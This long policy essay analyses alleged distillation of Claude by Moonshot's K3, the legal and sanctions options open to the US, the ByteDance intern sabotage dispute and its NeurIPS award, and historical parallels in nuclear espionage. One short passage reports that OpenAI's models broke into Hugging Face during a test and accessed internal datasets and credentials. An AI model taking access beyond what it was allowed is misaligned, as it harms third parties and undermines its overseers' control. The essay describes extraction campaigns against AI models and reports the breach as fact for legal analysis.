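Dean Ball, who previously advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that K3 was a very good model and that he didn't think its performance could be "explained away by distillation". He wrote this even though he works for OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in blaming distillation for a rival's success. For coding, he ranked K3 with the best public models of early 2026. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* describes distillation from Claude as clearly part of the explanation, but nothing close to all of it.

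Others give more credit to Moonshot's staff. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, thinks a small and extremely talented team made up for much of its chip shortage with strong research on architecture, data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Patel also points out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, similarly credits talent, infrastructure and resources.

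Mowshowitz adds that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. There was therefore no sudden jump to attribute to Fable, although distillation may have helped produce the trend.

The researcher Gavin Leech guesses that distillation from Claude accounts for 15 per cent of K3's unusually large gains on benchmarks, and training aimed at the benchmarks themselves for 25 per cent. Of the 15 points, he assigns only 3 to imitating Claude's answers. The other 12 come from using leading models to judge K3's own attempts or to grade training data that Moonshot had written. If he is right, tests that look for Claude's phrases in K3 could miss most of what Moonshot gained from distillation, because grading leaves fewer of those phrases in K3's writing than imitation does.

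Outsiders can do little better than guess how much distillation improved a model like K3. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that measuring this would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without, using data that only the Chinese developer has. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that the companies' large distillation campaigns are still evidence that the technique helps, because skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would not run them for nothing. But this shows only that distillation was worth what the companies spent on it, which was probably a small part of the cost of a model like K3.

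*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) compares DeepSeek's and MiniMax's use of Claude. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made about 150,000 exchanges and MiniMax about 13 million, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a developer gains.

The best evidence that distillation mattered is that two companies reportedly slowed down when it became harder. A source told Reuters in November that better safeguards at American companies had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Another said that they had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't show how much K3 had benefited from distillation. But if they are right, distillation was saving these companies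 a meaningful amount of time on models that they could eventually have built without it.

### Is distillation theft?

A court would probably not consider distillation theft, although American officials call it that. Trade-secret law is hard to apply because any customer can see a model's answers. The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim against a company that had copied life-insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but that did not necessarily entitle a competitor to take a large part of the database. Sokhansanj argues that the case is different because Compulife, the software company that sued, had a database to copy, and because the case also involved copied software code. A distiller makes the model write new text rather than reassembling something the developer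 had stored.

The developers would have a stronger claim if distillers had obtained something that ordinary customers cannot see, such as the full step-by-step reasoning that many developers hide. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers have obtained this reasoning, but CNAS lists extracting it among the main methods of distillation and cites a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that Google detected. K3's reasoning may resemble Claude's because Moonshot trained on the summaries that Anthropic shows to customers, or because Moonshot obtained the hidden version. Only the second explanation would help Anthropic much in a trade-secret case.

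Another problem with copyright is that American law does not accept an AI system as an author, so neither Anthropic nor anyone else owns a copyright in text that Claude writes without enough human creative input.

Breach of contract is much easier to establish. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing model, and it does not offer Claude in China. But courts normally base damages on the claimant's losses, and Anthropic would struggle to show how many customers it lost because of K3. It would also have to collect any damages from a company in Beijing.

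The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, fits the conduct better. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law when he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to search for his work. The Court reasoned that the law concerns whether someone may enter a part of a computer system, not why they do so. A customer who merely trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably hasn't broken it either. The situation is different if a company blocks a customer who then returns under a false identity. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's details to get protected records from a public website.

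Maldonado writes in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that campaigns using thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the hacking law, but that the United States can seldom prosecute people in China. Even if a case succeeded, it would be hard to use the law to claim K3 or its profits, because the law mostly compensates victims for harm to their computers and the cost of responding.

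Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the Trump administration treats authorised or small-scale distillation as normal, but calls it theft when companies do it on an industrial scale with fraudulent accounts or by evading controls. The distinction is reasonable, but the conduct the administration calls theft is closer to fraud. If Moonshot did what Anthropic alleges, it lied to get a service, but Anthropic still has its model and nobody has shown that Moonshot has a copy.

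### The charge of hypocrisy

Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February accusations by accusing the company of stealing training data on a massive scale. Musk has also acknowledged in court that his own company, xAI, distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distill one another's models.

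Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* offers several replies. One is that the distillers deliberately got around access controls with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. This does little to distinguish them from Anthropic, which downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. A better reply is that authors can sue American companies in American courts. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over those books but has no comparable way to make Moonshot pay.

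Just Security puts most weight on national security. It argues that China's military could use capabilities that came from American models, and that this would be worrying even if those models' developers had behaved just as badly. That is true, but it would be equally worrying if Moonshot had built K3 without any help from Claude. National security may therefore justify restricting Moonshot, but it is not evidence that K3 is stolen.

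China's Commerce Ministry also claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Even if they have, the cases are not very similar, because many Chinese developers publish their weights under permissive licences. An American company can usually run the model itself and does not need false accounts to access it.

### What Washington has proposed

The White House had set out its position three months before K3. In a memorandum of 23 April, Kratsios promised to tell American companies what the government knew about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate and develop better defences. He also promised to "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

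The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes how it would work.

1. Within 180 days, the government would identify the foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the services that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It would report to Congress 30 days later, update the report every year for three years, and publish a list of the attackers.
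3. The committee that runs the Entity List would vote on whether to add each one.
4. The president could also freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions, but would not have to.

Just Security defends leaving this to the president's discretion, because a threat gives a company a reason to stop only if the government can withdraw it. It also hopes that the reports would establish how much each developer depends on distillation. Those reports may be the most valuable part of the bill, since Kratsios's post did not establish this.

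Critics object to the bill's reliance on terms of service and its weak rules of evidence, and they also worry about its effect on researchers. 何 reports that experts want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. Maldonado fears that a badly drafted law could make ordinary academic testing a crime, since testing a model also means sending it many questions and recording the answers. Cloud companies worry about the cost of checking their customers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, but it does not appear to have become law.

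Just Security's earlier article argues that the government already has the powers it needs and should use them in stages. The government would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued, the president would stop American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and would sanction the executives and engineers involved. The president would freeze the companies' own property only after that. At each stage, the government would say what the companies had to do to have the measures lifted. The plan suits a case like Moonshot's, where the evidence is incomplete and the aim is to change what the company does next.

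A ban on government use would be simpler. Ball says that NASA, Congress and several departments, including those for war, energy and commerce, have already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, replied that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek and had allowed exceptions. A ban is the easiest measure to justify because a government can choose its own software without proving theft, but Moonshot would probably lose very little from it.

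Officials have also considered much broader restrictions. One proposed executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Mowshowitz thinks this would have amounted to a ban. Officials who did not want to stifle innovation stopped the order. In July, however, Trump again threatened to block access to Chinese models.

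### No sanctions on Moonshot yet

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot. The October PAIPA sanctions, which Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes as the first against Chinese entities, concerned Linwei Ding's theft from Google.

Diplomacy is probably part of the reason. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department held off for fear of increasing tensions with Beijing. By June 2026 it had made no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

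Being placed on the Entity List would probably not have stopped Moonshot. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, when the Commerce Department accused it of helping to modernise China's military. The company has continued to release strong models and now has a data centre that uses only Chinese chips. Freezing Moonshot's property would be more serious, because it would frighten investors and banks. In July Moonshot was trying to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion and preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. Bessent's threat alone may have made some American investors hesitate.

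### Copies that nobody can recall

Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July, five days after Kratsios's post. That day LMSYS (2026), which makes software for running language models, announced that its software supported K3. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of the model on Hugging Face, shows that the weights use a compressed four-bit format, so the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Once other people had downloaded the model, Moonshot could not have withdrawn it, even under an American court order.

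Few people can run K3 at home, however. It runs well only on racks of chips that cost $4 million to $6 million each, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Most American users therefore depend on a company that hosts the model, and the government could try to make American hosts stop. But IEEPA does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exception to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A hosting company could argue that the exception also covers published weights. No court seems to have decided whether it does.

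A ban would also affect many American businesses that have done nothing wrong. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Chinese models have accounted for at least 30 per cent of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, every week since February. Uber and Airbnb have acknowledged using Chinese models. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access, according to the Chinese ministry's statement. In April two House committees began investigating how companies use these models and wrote to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

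K3's users would lose fairly little if only K3 were banned. The Decoder cites tests in which K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a better model, and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. A ban on all Chinese models would hurt users of the smaller and cheaper ones more. Moonshot might lose less than either group, because it earns most directly from customers who use its own servers and may earn nothing from American companies that run the published weights elsewhere.

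### Delaying the next model

Moonshot has not been punished for K3, but restrictions on future chips and data have affected it. The company has released a major model about every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that chips available in China could not make up the difference. One of them estimated that K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

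Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November. That model was not ready, so the company released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model a quarter of that size, and said a new design let it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion weights. If that is true, the delay may matter less than it seems.

These delays come from two different measures. The Commerce Department's November rule on renting chips abroad applies to every company headquartered in China, including those that nobody has accused of distillation. This makes the rule much easier to apply, because nobody has to prove anything about K3. But a company gains nothing under the rule by avoiding distillation or, in Moonshot's case, by giving it up. The rule could also delay Moonshot for longer than the time it saved by copying Claude. Courts try to avoid that result when they limit a ban to the length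 of a head start.

The rule also may not keep working. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, though the rule covers large data centres there too. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in July that shutting China out would only push it to build its own alternatives. Huang has a financial interest in selling chips, but Moonshot's plans support his argument.

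Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards are much more targeted, because they mostly affect companies trying to distil. But Moonshot could switch to Google's and Meta's models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation in the spring, but uncertainty about competition law has limited what they exchange. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the FTC confirm that rivals may share details of fraudulent accounts. This would not require a new law or any finding about how Moonshot built K3.

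## The ByteDance sabotage suit and the prize-winning paper

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Keyu Tian for interfering with colleagues' training runs, and then sued him. Less than three weeks after ByteDance filed the suit, a paper with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. ByteDance did not accuse Tian of stealing a model, so a court had no copy to order deleted or product to ban.

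### What Tian admits and what others allege

Tian joined ByteDance as an intern in 2021 and stayed for three years. In 2024 he was extending VAR, an image generator, to make pictures from written descriptions. His project had more than a thousand chips. That April his group started work on a video generator called Goku, and in June managers began to favour Goku when allocating chips.

ByteDance told staff in November 2024 that Tian had attacked the group's training runs because he was unhappy with how it shared resources. The company had ended his internship in August and reported him to his university. But it called rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses above $10 million seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

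On a podcast on 12 October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been shutting down quieter colleagues' jobs, that managers had done nothing, and that he had stopped this intern's jobs in return. He admitted that this was wrong, and told Bloomberg it had been a "vigilante act". The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) that within 13 hours a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters appeared online, naming five former colleagues as witnesses.

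| | Tian | ByteDance | Former colleagues' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | About ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Stopped or froze jobs about five times | Wrote and altered code to attack training runs | Altered shared software and a model's weights so that the faults looked accidental |
| Whose work | One intern's | The group's research projects | Goku and LlamaGen, a smaller image project |
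| Why | To stop that intern bullying others | Unhappiness over resources | His own project was short of chips |

The statement includes code and a detailed timeline, and ByteDance's notice also contradicts Tian on how long the interference lasted. But ByteDance is suing him, and no court is known to have ruled on the colleagues' allegations. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), which compares the three accounts, adds that none of the five had commented publicly by 16 October. Only Tian's deliberate interference with someone else's work is certain, because he admits it.

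The statement also alleges that the image generator that Tian let colleagues try every day was really PixArt, a free public model. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to this allegation when 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) appeared.

### The first ruling

According to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, ByteDance asked a Beijing court for a public apology, 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a further 20,000 yuan for expenses. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) noted that Chinese companies often sue employees, but that a claim of this size against an intern is unusual.

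The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim in tort (the law of wrongful harm) and did not order an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeited all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages.

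Tian called the award fair, but ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The judgment has not been published, so it is unclear whether ByteDance failed to prove its losses or its tort claim failed for another reason. The reports do not mention any criminal charge.

### The dispute over the award

VAR starts with a tiny, coarse version of the whole picture and predicts larger and sharper ones. Earlier generators of its type built a picture one patch at a time. On a standard test, VAR's approach cut the error score from 18.65 to 1.73 and made the generator about 20 times faster, 虎嗅网 reported.

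An anonymous open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, accepts that the paper is technically sound. It alleges that Tian broke into company systems to get chips for VAR and sabotaged other projects so that his own could have all the resources. It argues that honouring work done this way is unfair to the other winners and teaches researchers that success excuses misconduct. It urges NeurIPS to reconsider the award and ByteDance to retract the paper.

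The dates greatly weaken the claim about chips. The VAR paper appeared online in April 2024, and the NeurIPS deadline was in May. ByteDance dates the misconduct to June and July, when the paper was already under review. The former colleagues allege an earlier attack, in March, on LlamaGen, but that project used fewer than 100 chips. The fight over chips that they describe came later and concerned a different model from the one in the paper, a version of VAR that works from written descriptions. The alleged PixArt demonstration also concerned that later version. If it happened, it is a good reason to check everything else Tian reported, but other researchers can check the paper because ByteDance has published VAR's code.

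Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* that the prize committees considered all accepted papers equally and judged them on scientific merit. When people questioned the choice of Tian's paper, NeurIPS replied that it did not consider authors separately, according to 虎嗅网. NeurIPS does not appear to have withdrawn the award or announced an investigation. Some researchers welcomed this. A blogger wrote in *tiktok intern neurips drama* that they were glad bad publicity had not biased the reviewers or the committee.

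NeurIPS reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, which stops them from favouring famous authors or punishing unpopular ones. That is a good reason to ignore Tian's conduct when deciding whether to accept his paper, but a weaker reason to ignore it when awarding a prize, because the organisers know the names by then. A committee that must ignore authorship cannot take misconduct into account, so someone else at the conference would have to.

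It is also uncertain whether sabotage would count as research misconduct. Most definitions cover inventing results, falsifying them and plagiarism, and a saboteur may do none of these in their own paper. But the US Office of Research Integrity stretched the definition in 2011, when it found that a University of Michigan researcher who had secretly ruined a colleague's experiments had falsified research, because the tampering made the colleague's results false.

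NeurIPS lists Yi Jiang, Zehuan Yuan, Bingyue Peng and Liwei Wang as Tian's co-authors. Nobody has publicly accused them of sabotage. Jiang claims on a personal website to have led VAR "from initial concept to implementation". Withdrawing the prize would punish all four for what Tian did to other people.

NeurIPS was right not to withdraw the prize in December 2024, when it had an anonymous letter, a lawsuit that had barely begun and no admission from Tian. It now has his admission and a court ruling, but neither connects the interference with the paper. Computing records showing that Tian trained the paper's models on chips he had taken from colleagues would establish that connection.

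### Truth, use and credit

People who argue about the award often conflate whether to believe the paper, whether to use its method, and whether to honour its authors.

Tian's behavior does not affect whether the method works. Readers normally take a retraction to mean that a result is unreliable, so ByteDance would mislead them by retracting a paper that even the critics consider sound.

Using VAR is harmless here, though whether to use work tied to wrongdoing is a much more serious question when researchers obtained their data by torturing prisoners. After Tian left, ByteDance's own researchers built two more generators, Infinity and InfinityStar, on VAR. If they had refused to use it, the sabotage would have harmed their group even more.

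Credit is harder because it can both record who did the work and honour them. If NeurIPS or ByteDance removed Tian's name from the author list as a punishment, the list would be false. But a conference can give the paper a prize without celebrating everyone who wrote it, for instance by inviting only Tian's co-authors to accept the prize.

The credit has also helped Tian raise money. In October 2026 his start-up, which has no product or official name yet, raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million. It is developing "world models", which predict how objects move and scenes change, and its work builds on the prize-winning research, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*. Tian acknowledged on the podcast that the scandal and the prize had brought him a lot of attention.

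Because of Tian's past, an AI company withdrew a job offer, and one investment fund questioned him repeatedly about ByteDance and then declined to invest. Other investors did back his start-up. They are paying for his skill and reputation, and nobody has shown that the start-up uses anything he took from ByteDance, so their position differs from that of MiraclePlus, the fund accused of financing Linwei Ding's company.

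### Putting a price on lost time

A court can order a thief to delete stolen weights, but it cannot restore researchers' lost months. It is also harder to put a monetary value on lost time than on copying, as two other cases involving ByteDance illustrate.

In 2025 a Beijing appeals court held that a rival's camera app unlawfully used the architecture and parameters of a ByteDance model that turned photographs into comic-style pictures, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025). ByteDance lost the other case. Lv (2025) reported in *China’s Supreme Court Orders ByteDance to Pay USD11 Million to Meishe* that it had to pay the software company Meishe 82.7 million yuan for copying code into eight products, about 165 times what Tian has to pay. In both cases the judges could examine a finished product that contained someone else's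 work.

A saboteur leaves no such product, so the victim first has to show which failures the saboteur caused. Large training runs often fail anyway. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or nearly eight a day. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days without sabotage. The former colleagues say that Goku's training at first stopped every day or two, which may have been normal. They say that it later could barely run for two or three hours, which was not normal.

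The victim can then price the chip and staff time that the sabotage wasted. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the $1.1 million ByteDance sought would rent 1,000 chips for about 23 days. Salaries would add to the loss, because staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle reportedly took turns watching the runs around the clock. These losses are probably the fairest basis for an award, as long as the court subtracts the time that ordinary faults would have wasted.

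Such an award still leaves out what the researchers would have achieved with the time. In the Michigan case, the judge at first ordered the saboteur to pay about $8,800 for ruined materials, which did not cover the months the colleague had lost. ByteDance would struggle to prove a larger commercial loss. It had three teams working on video generation in mid-2024 and announced two other video models that September, so a delay to Goku may not have delayed its products.

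English courts sometimes compensate people for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), an actress missed the final stage of a contest because the organiser did not give her proper notice. She was one of 50 finalists for 12 prizes, and the court upheld her award of £100 even though she might have won nothing. A judge could treat an AI company similarly. If sabotage deprived it of a 30 per cent chance of a contract that would have earned $10 million in profit, the chance was worth $3 million. But the court would need an estimate of that 30 per cent, and after months of sabotage the company's own records would be a poor basis for one.

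If the saboteur were a rival company, a judge could also adapt the head-start ban from *Winston Research* and keep its product off the market for as long as it had delayed the victim's. This would remove its advantage over the victim. Other competitors would still have moved ahead in the meantime, as the Chinese company Kuaishou did when it released its video generator, Kling, in June 2024. (When one state sabotages another, there is seldom a court that can order any of this.)

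### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Responsibility is less clear when no person meant to attack anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. A model cannot be sued or prosecuted, so any case would have to be against OpenAI or its staff. The main American hacking law generally requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove against people who intended only to run a test. Hugging Face could instead sue OpenAI for negligently failing to contain its models and seek the cost of investigating the break-in and replacing the credentials, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Safety researchers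 should still use the break-in as evidence of what the models can do. But OpenAI should not count any test answers that the models produced with the help of the data they accessed.

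## Pakistan's bomb: how states treat a capability built on stolen designs

ByteDance could take its former intern to court, but no court could make Pakistan give up the nuclear weapons it had built with the help of stolen Dutch centrifuge designs. The Netherlands could prosecute only an engineer who had already left the country, and other governments had to decide for themselves how to treat Pakistan's weapons. Governments would be in the same position if an intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model.

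### Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the type a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier, unwanted type drifts towards the wall, and thousands of centrifuges in sequence can raise the useful share to weapons grade. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing these machines through a joint company, Urenco, whose Dutch plant was at Almelo.

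Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor on the project in 1972. India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister that year to offer his help. He also spent 16 days at Almelo, translating secret German reports on an advanced centrifuge. In December 1975 he went to Pakistan on holiday and stayed, bringing copied designs and a good knowledge of which European companies made the parts.

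Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, was based on a Urenco machine called CNOR, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). Its successor used a German design from the same programme and could spin twice as fast.

Dutch officials had suspected Khan before he left. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Ruud Lubbers, the economy minister at the time, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him, though this is one politician's recollection. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* reports that a Dutch government inquiry found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained secrets through Khan but could not prove that he had deliberately taken them.

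In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, points out that the case concerned only two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because Khan had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors decided not to try again because, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology, they could not serve a summons in Pakistan or obtain the documents he had taken there. The Netherlands declared Khan unwelcome but let him visit at least three times on humanitarian grounds, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. His Dutch business partner, Henk Slebos, received a 12-month sentence in 1985 for illegal exports.

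Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to diplomats cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, the equipment in Libya was clearly based on Urenco designs. Libya abandoned its programme and lost its centrifuges, and in January 2004 an American aircraft flew some of the equipment to Tennessee. A few days later Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Musharraf pardoned him, and Pakistan kept its own centrifuges. When Khan died in 2021, the defence minister said that Pakistan would always honour his services, NL Times reported.

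### Sanctions that came and went

The United States punished Pakistan for its nuclear programme several times and lifted the punishment whenever it needed Pakistan's help. The table draws on accounts by the Carnegie Endowment (2001), the Congressional Research Service (2002) and the American broadcaster PBS.

| Year | What the United States did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Cut off aid under the Symington Amendment | Pakistan was importing equipment for Kahuta, an enrichment plant closed to international inspectors |
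| 1981 | Waived the Symington Amendment | Soviet troops had invaded neighbouring Afghanistan |
| 1990 | Cut off aid and arms sales under the Pressler Amendment | The president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device |
| 1998 | Imposed further sanctions on Pakistan and India under the Glenn Amendment | Both countries had tested nuclear weapons |
| 1999 | Waived some nuclear sanctions, but added others on Pakistan | Congress had allowed waivers; the Pakistani army then took power in a coup |
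| 2001 | Waived the remaining nuclear sanctions, and then the coup sanctions | Washington wanted Pakistan's help after the attacks of 11 September |

The amendments imposed these sanctions for uninspected enrichment, possession of a bomb and testing, not for theft. They would have applied even if Pakistani engineers had designed the centrifuges themselves. The 1998 sanctions also covered India, which had not used Khan's designs.

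The sanctions hurt Pakistan but didn't stop its programme. After 1990 the United States held back 28 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had been paying for, and stored some of them in the Arizona desert. Sanctions had little effect on India, which had a larger economy. India's finance minister said in 2001 that, except for certain defence supplies, they "had no meaning" for the Indian economy, according to the Arms Control Association.

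This is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter the theft of model weights. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, with a detailed secret plan and a vaguer public statement. But the Symington Amendment was an act of Congress, about as firm a commitment as the United States can make, and Congress waived it for Pakistan after two years.

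The prospects are somewhat better for AI, because a penalty needs to last only as long as the stolen model is useful. Two years might be enough to deprive a thief of most of the benefit, unless the thief had already used the model to train a successor.

### Nuclear weapons without the status

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Pakistan never joined the treaty, so building a bomb did not violate it. But Pakistan could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

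After the 1998 tests, the UN Security Council stated unanimously in Resolution 1172 that India or Pakistan "cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State". The Council has not changed that position since.

In practice, other governments deal with Pakistan as a nuclear power. The United States made it a "major non-NATO ally" in 2004, four months after Khan's confession. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. Outside experts estimate that Pakistan now has about 170 warheads.

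The treaty's cut-off date applied regardless of where a country got its designs. The Soviet Union easily qualified as a nuclear-weapon state, even though its first bomb was copied from a stolen American design.

### How much time did Soviet spies save?

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that the Soviet project's leaders chose to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They tested their version on 29 August 1949.

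The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* suggests that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. The next Soviet bomb provides a rough check on these estimates. Soviet scientists designed it themselves and tested it in September 1951, 25 months after they tested their copy of the American bomb. But they had learned from building the copy, and they might have finished their own design sooner if they had needed it sooner.

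Any such estimate depends on what would otherwise have delayed the project. A stolen design saves no time while a country is still looking for uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. The Americans controlled 97 per cent of the known supply, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?* Soviet scientists who went to Germany in May 1945 had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in one town. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, believed this find alone had saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor.

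Fuchs probably saved the Soviet scientists the most time by warning them that plutonium from a reactor releases stray neutrons, which would make the simplest type of bomb fizzle. They had no plutonium to test, so without the warning they might have learned this only after their reactor had produced some, and then had to start on a harder design.

A victim's estimate of how long a rival would have needed without the theft is also risky to rely on. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. Gordin notes that these forecasts did not explicitly allow for espionage. If we treat them as estimates of development without it, the spies saved 11 to 16 years by Groves's figure and about two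 by the physicists'. Groves's forecast was much less accurate, although he knew more secrets than anyone. He had identified the right obstacles but underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would overcome them. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people.

A court trying to measure a head start, as in Motorola's case against Hytera, would also have trouble relying on the thief's witnesses, even honest ones. The Soviet physicist Kurchatov kept stolen documents in his desk and passed on their contents as his own suggestions. Other physicists then researched those ideas themselves, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). Many believed for decades that they had invented the bomb themselves. Engineers at an AI company could sincerely make the same mistake about their own work if their manager had seen a rival's training methods and passed them on as suggestions.

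### No right arises from a wrong

The legal maxim *ex injuria jus non oritur* means that no right arises from a wrong. Between states, it has mostly concerned territory. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any situation that Japan or China brought about in breach of the 1928 pact against war. Most members of the League of Nations adopted this policy, which became known as the Stimson doctrine. Japan nevertheless held Manchuria until 1945.

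South Africa kept governing Namibia after the UN ended its right to do so. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that other states must not recognise South African rule there as lawful. The court made an exception for official acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, so that Namibians would not suffer from this non-recognition.

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) turned this practice into general rules. Article 40 covers serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside even by treaty, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. A breach is serious if it involves a gross or systematic failure to obey the norm. Article 41 then gives every state three duties:

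- to cooperate, by lawful means, to end the breach
- not to recognise the resulting situation as lawful
- not to help maintain that situation.

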